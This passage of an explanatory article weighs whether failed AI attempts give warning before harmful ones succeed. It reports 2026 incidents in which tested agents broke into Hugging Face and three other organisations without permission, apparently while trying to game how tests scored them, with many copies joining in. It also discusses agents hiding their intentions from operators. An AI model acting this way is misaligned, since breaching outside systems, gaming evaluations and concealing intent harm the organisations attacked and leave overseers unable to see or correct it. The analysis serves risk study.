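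Cotra would like this to be true, because harms would then appear first in smaller forms. But she worries that developers will put most of their effort into using AI for AI research, training it in simulations and inside their own companies. A flexible system could then reach the outside world without clumsier predecessors to prepare people for it. She also thinks models mainly fall short at noticing their own errors and learning from little data. If those abilities reach human level, many failures might disappear at about the same time.

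Their disagreement depends largely on how well skills learned in easy settings carry over to difficult ones. The trials described earlier provide some evidence for both sides. Claude Opus 4.7's quick progress with the robot fits Cotra's concern, while the slow progress of the shops and the café fits Narayanan's expectation.

Both favour more transparency about how AI companies use their own systems. Transparency would let outsiders see changes before they appeared in products, so people would depend less on a conspicuous failure for that information. Narayanan said that evidence of companies handing over broad decisions to AI would substantially change his views.

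### The incidents of 2026

In several tests during 2026, agents reached real outside systems without permission. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Other unauthorised attempts during the year failed.

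These incidents support part of the argument, since flawed systems did alarming things before any catastrophe and developers responded. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training. But several of the attempts got in, so the sequence wasn't failure first and success later. People also noticed late. In the Hugging Face case, the organisation under attack made the incident public before the developer had identified its own agents as the likely cause.

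The incidents are weaker evidence about systems that seek power. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. Nobody has shown that the agents misjudged a plan to take control of anything. Still, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined in, which casts doubt on the assumption that many copies of a model will act independently.

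These attempts are known because someone investigated them and published the findings. The public record can't show how many similar attempts went unnoticed, so it can't show what share of all attempts failed.

### How long failures stay informative

A failed attempt shows outsiders that something is possible, and they can then build defences. The developer learns what to fix, and its next model may not fail in the same way. The agent may keep a record of what went wrong, and an account of the incident may end up in the training data of later models.

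Learning from failed attempts could reduce the number of warnings before a harmful attempt succeeds. Suppose that a certain kind of harmful attempt fails 90% of the time and nobody learns from the failures. On average, there will be nine failures before the first success. If each failure instead leads to improvements that cut the failure rate by a fifth, from 90% to 72%, then 58% and so on, the average drops to about 2.2. If observers recognise only half of those failures as harmful attempts, they get about one warning.

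The figures are invented, and learning from a failure can also lead to fewer attempts, since a developer may remove the harmful behaviour or restrict the agent's access. The calculation applies when a fix makes the agent more capable without making it safer. A particular risk is that developers correct only the failures they can see, which would tend to leave the ones nobody notices.

The same applies to better self-assessment. An agent that knows its limits will order fewer useless eggs, and its operator will see fewer of the mistakes that reveal what it can't do. The operator can still learn about these limits from a cooperative agent's questions, because asking whether the kitchen has a stove reveals the same gap in knowledge as the wrong order would have. An agent that was hiding its intentions would have no reason to ask. Developers could record such questions and publish how often agents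 ask them.
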